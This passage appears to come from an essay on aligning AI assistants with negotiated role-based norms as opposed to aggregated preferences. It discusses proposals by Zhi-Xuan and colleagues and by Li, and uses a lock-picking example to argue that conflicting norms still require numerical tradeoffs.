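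One proposal is to align an AI system with norms that suit its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For a general assistant, the norm is roughly what we expect of a good human assistant. The AI should admit when it is unsure what a user wants. When she can't compare her options, it should inform her without pretending to know which is better. It should put her considered values above a passing request and respect other people.

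They argue that RLHF already does some of this. Annotators who judge whether a response is helpful or harmless apply a standard instead of reporting what they want for themselves. The question they are asked therefore matters a great deal. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet many of them might think developers shouldn't offer one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. They worry about a general assistant that adds up scores across all its tasks, since it would have an incentive to steer people toward requests that are easy to satisfy. To avoid this, they suggest preferences that are complete within each context but have gaps between contexts. They concede that it is unclear how to build this at scale. Their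 paper is a research agenda and has no results to compare with those for Nash learning.

Agreeing on the norms also takes work. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses trained to focus on the whole patient and physicians trained to focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their judgments would hide this difference, but asking each group to work out its own norms takes time and organization, which disadvantaged communities may have the least of.

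A more basic objection is that norms conflict, and resolving the conflicts reintroduces numerical tradeoffs. Suppose an assistant should be helpful but shouldn't assist burglars, and people ask it how to open a lock. If it answers whenever the chance that the person is a burglar is below 1 percent, it treats the harm of helping one burglar as equal to the benefit of helping 99 honest people. If its limit for questions about alarms is 5 percent, that exchange rate is only 19 to 1. When the stakes are the same for both kinds of question, moving both limits toward a common rate would help more honest people without helping more burglars. This is an argument for using one exchange rate, and therefore a utility function over these outcomes.

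A defender of norms can reply that the rate describes only how an assistant should handle one kind of request, not everything a person values. The norms might also settle only a range, such as any rate between 20 and 200 to 1, which a set of utility functions could represent. Or they might forbid some trade-offs altogether, but an absolute ban on helping burglars would rule out answering any question about locks, because there is always some chance that a burglar is asking. Leaving hard choices to the person asking works when she alone bears the consequences, but here other people bear them too. Norms can therefore limit where an assistant relies on numbers and change what the numbers measure, but an assistant that has to act under risk will still need some numbers.
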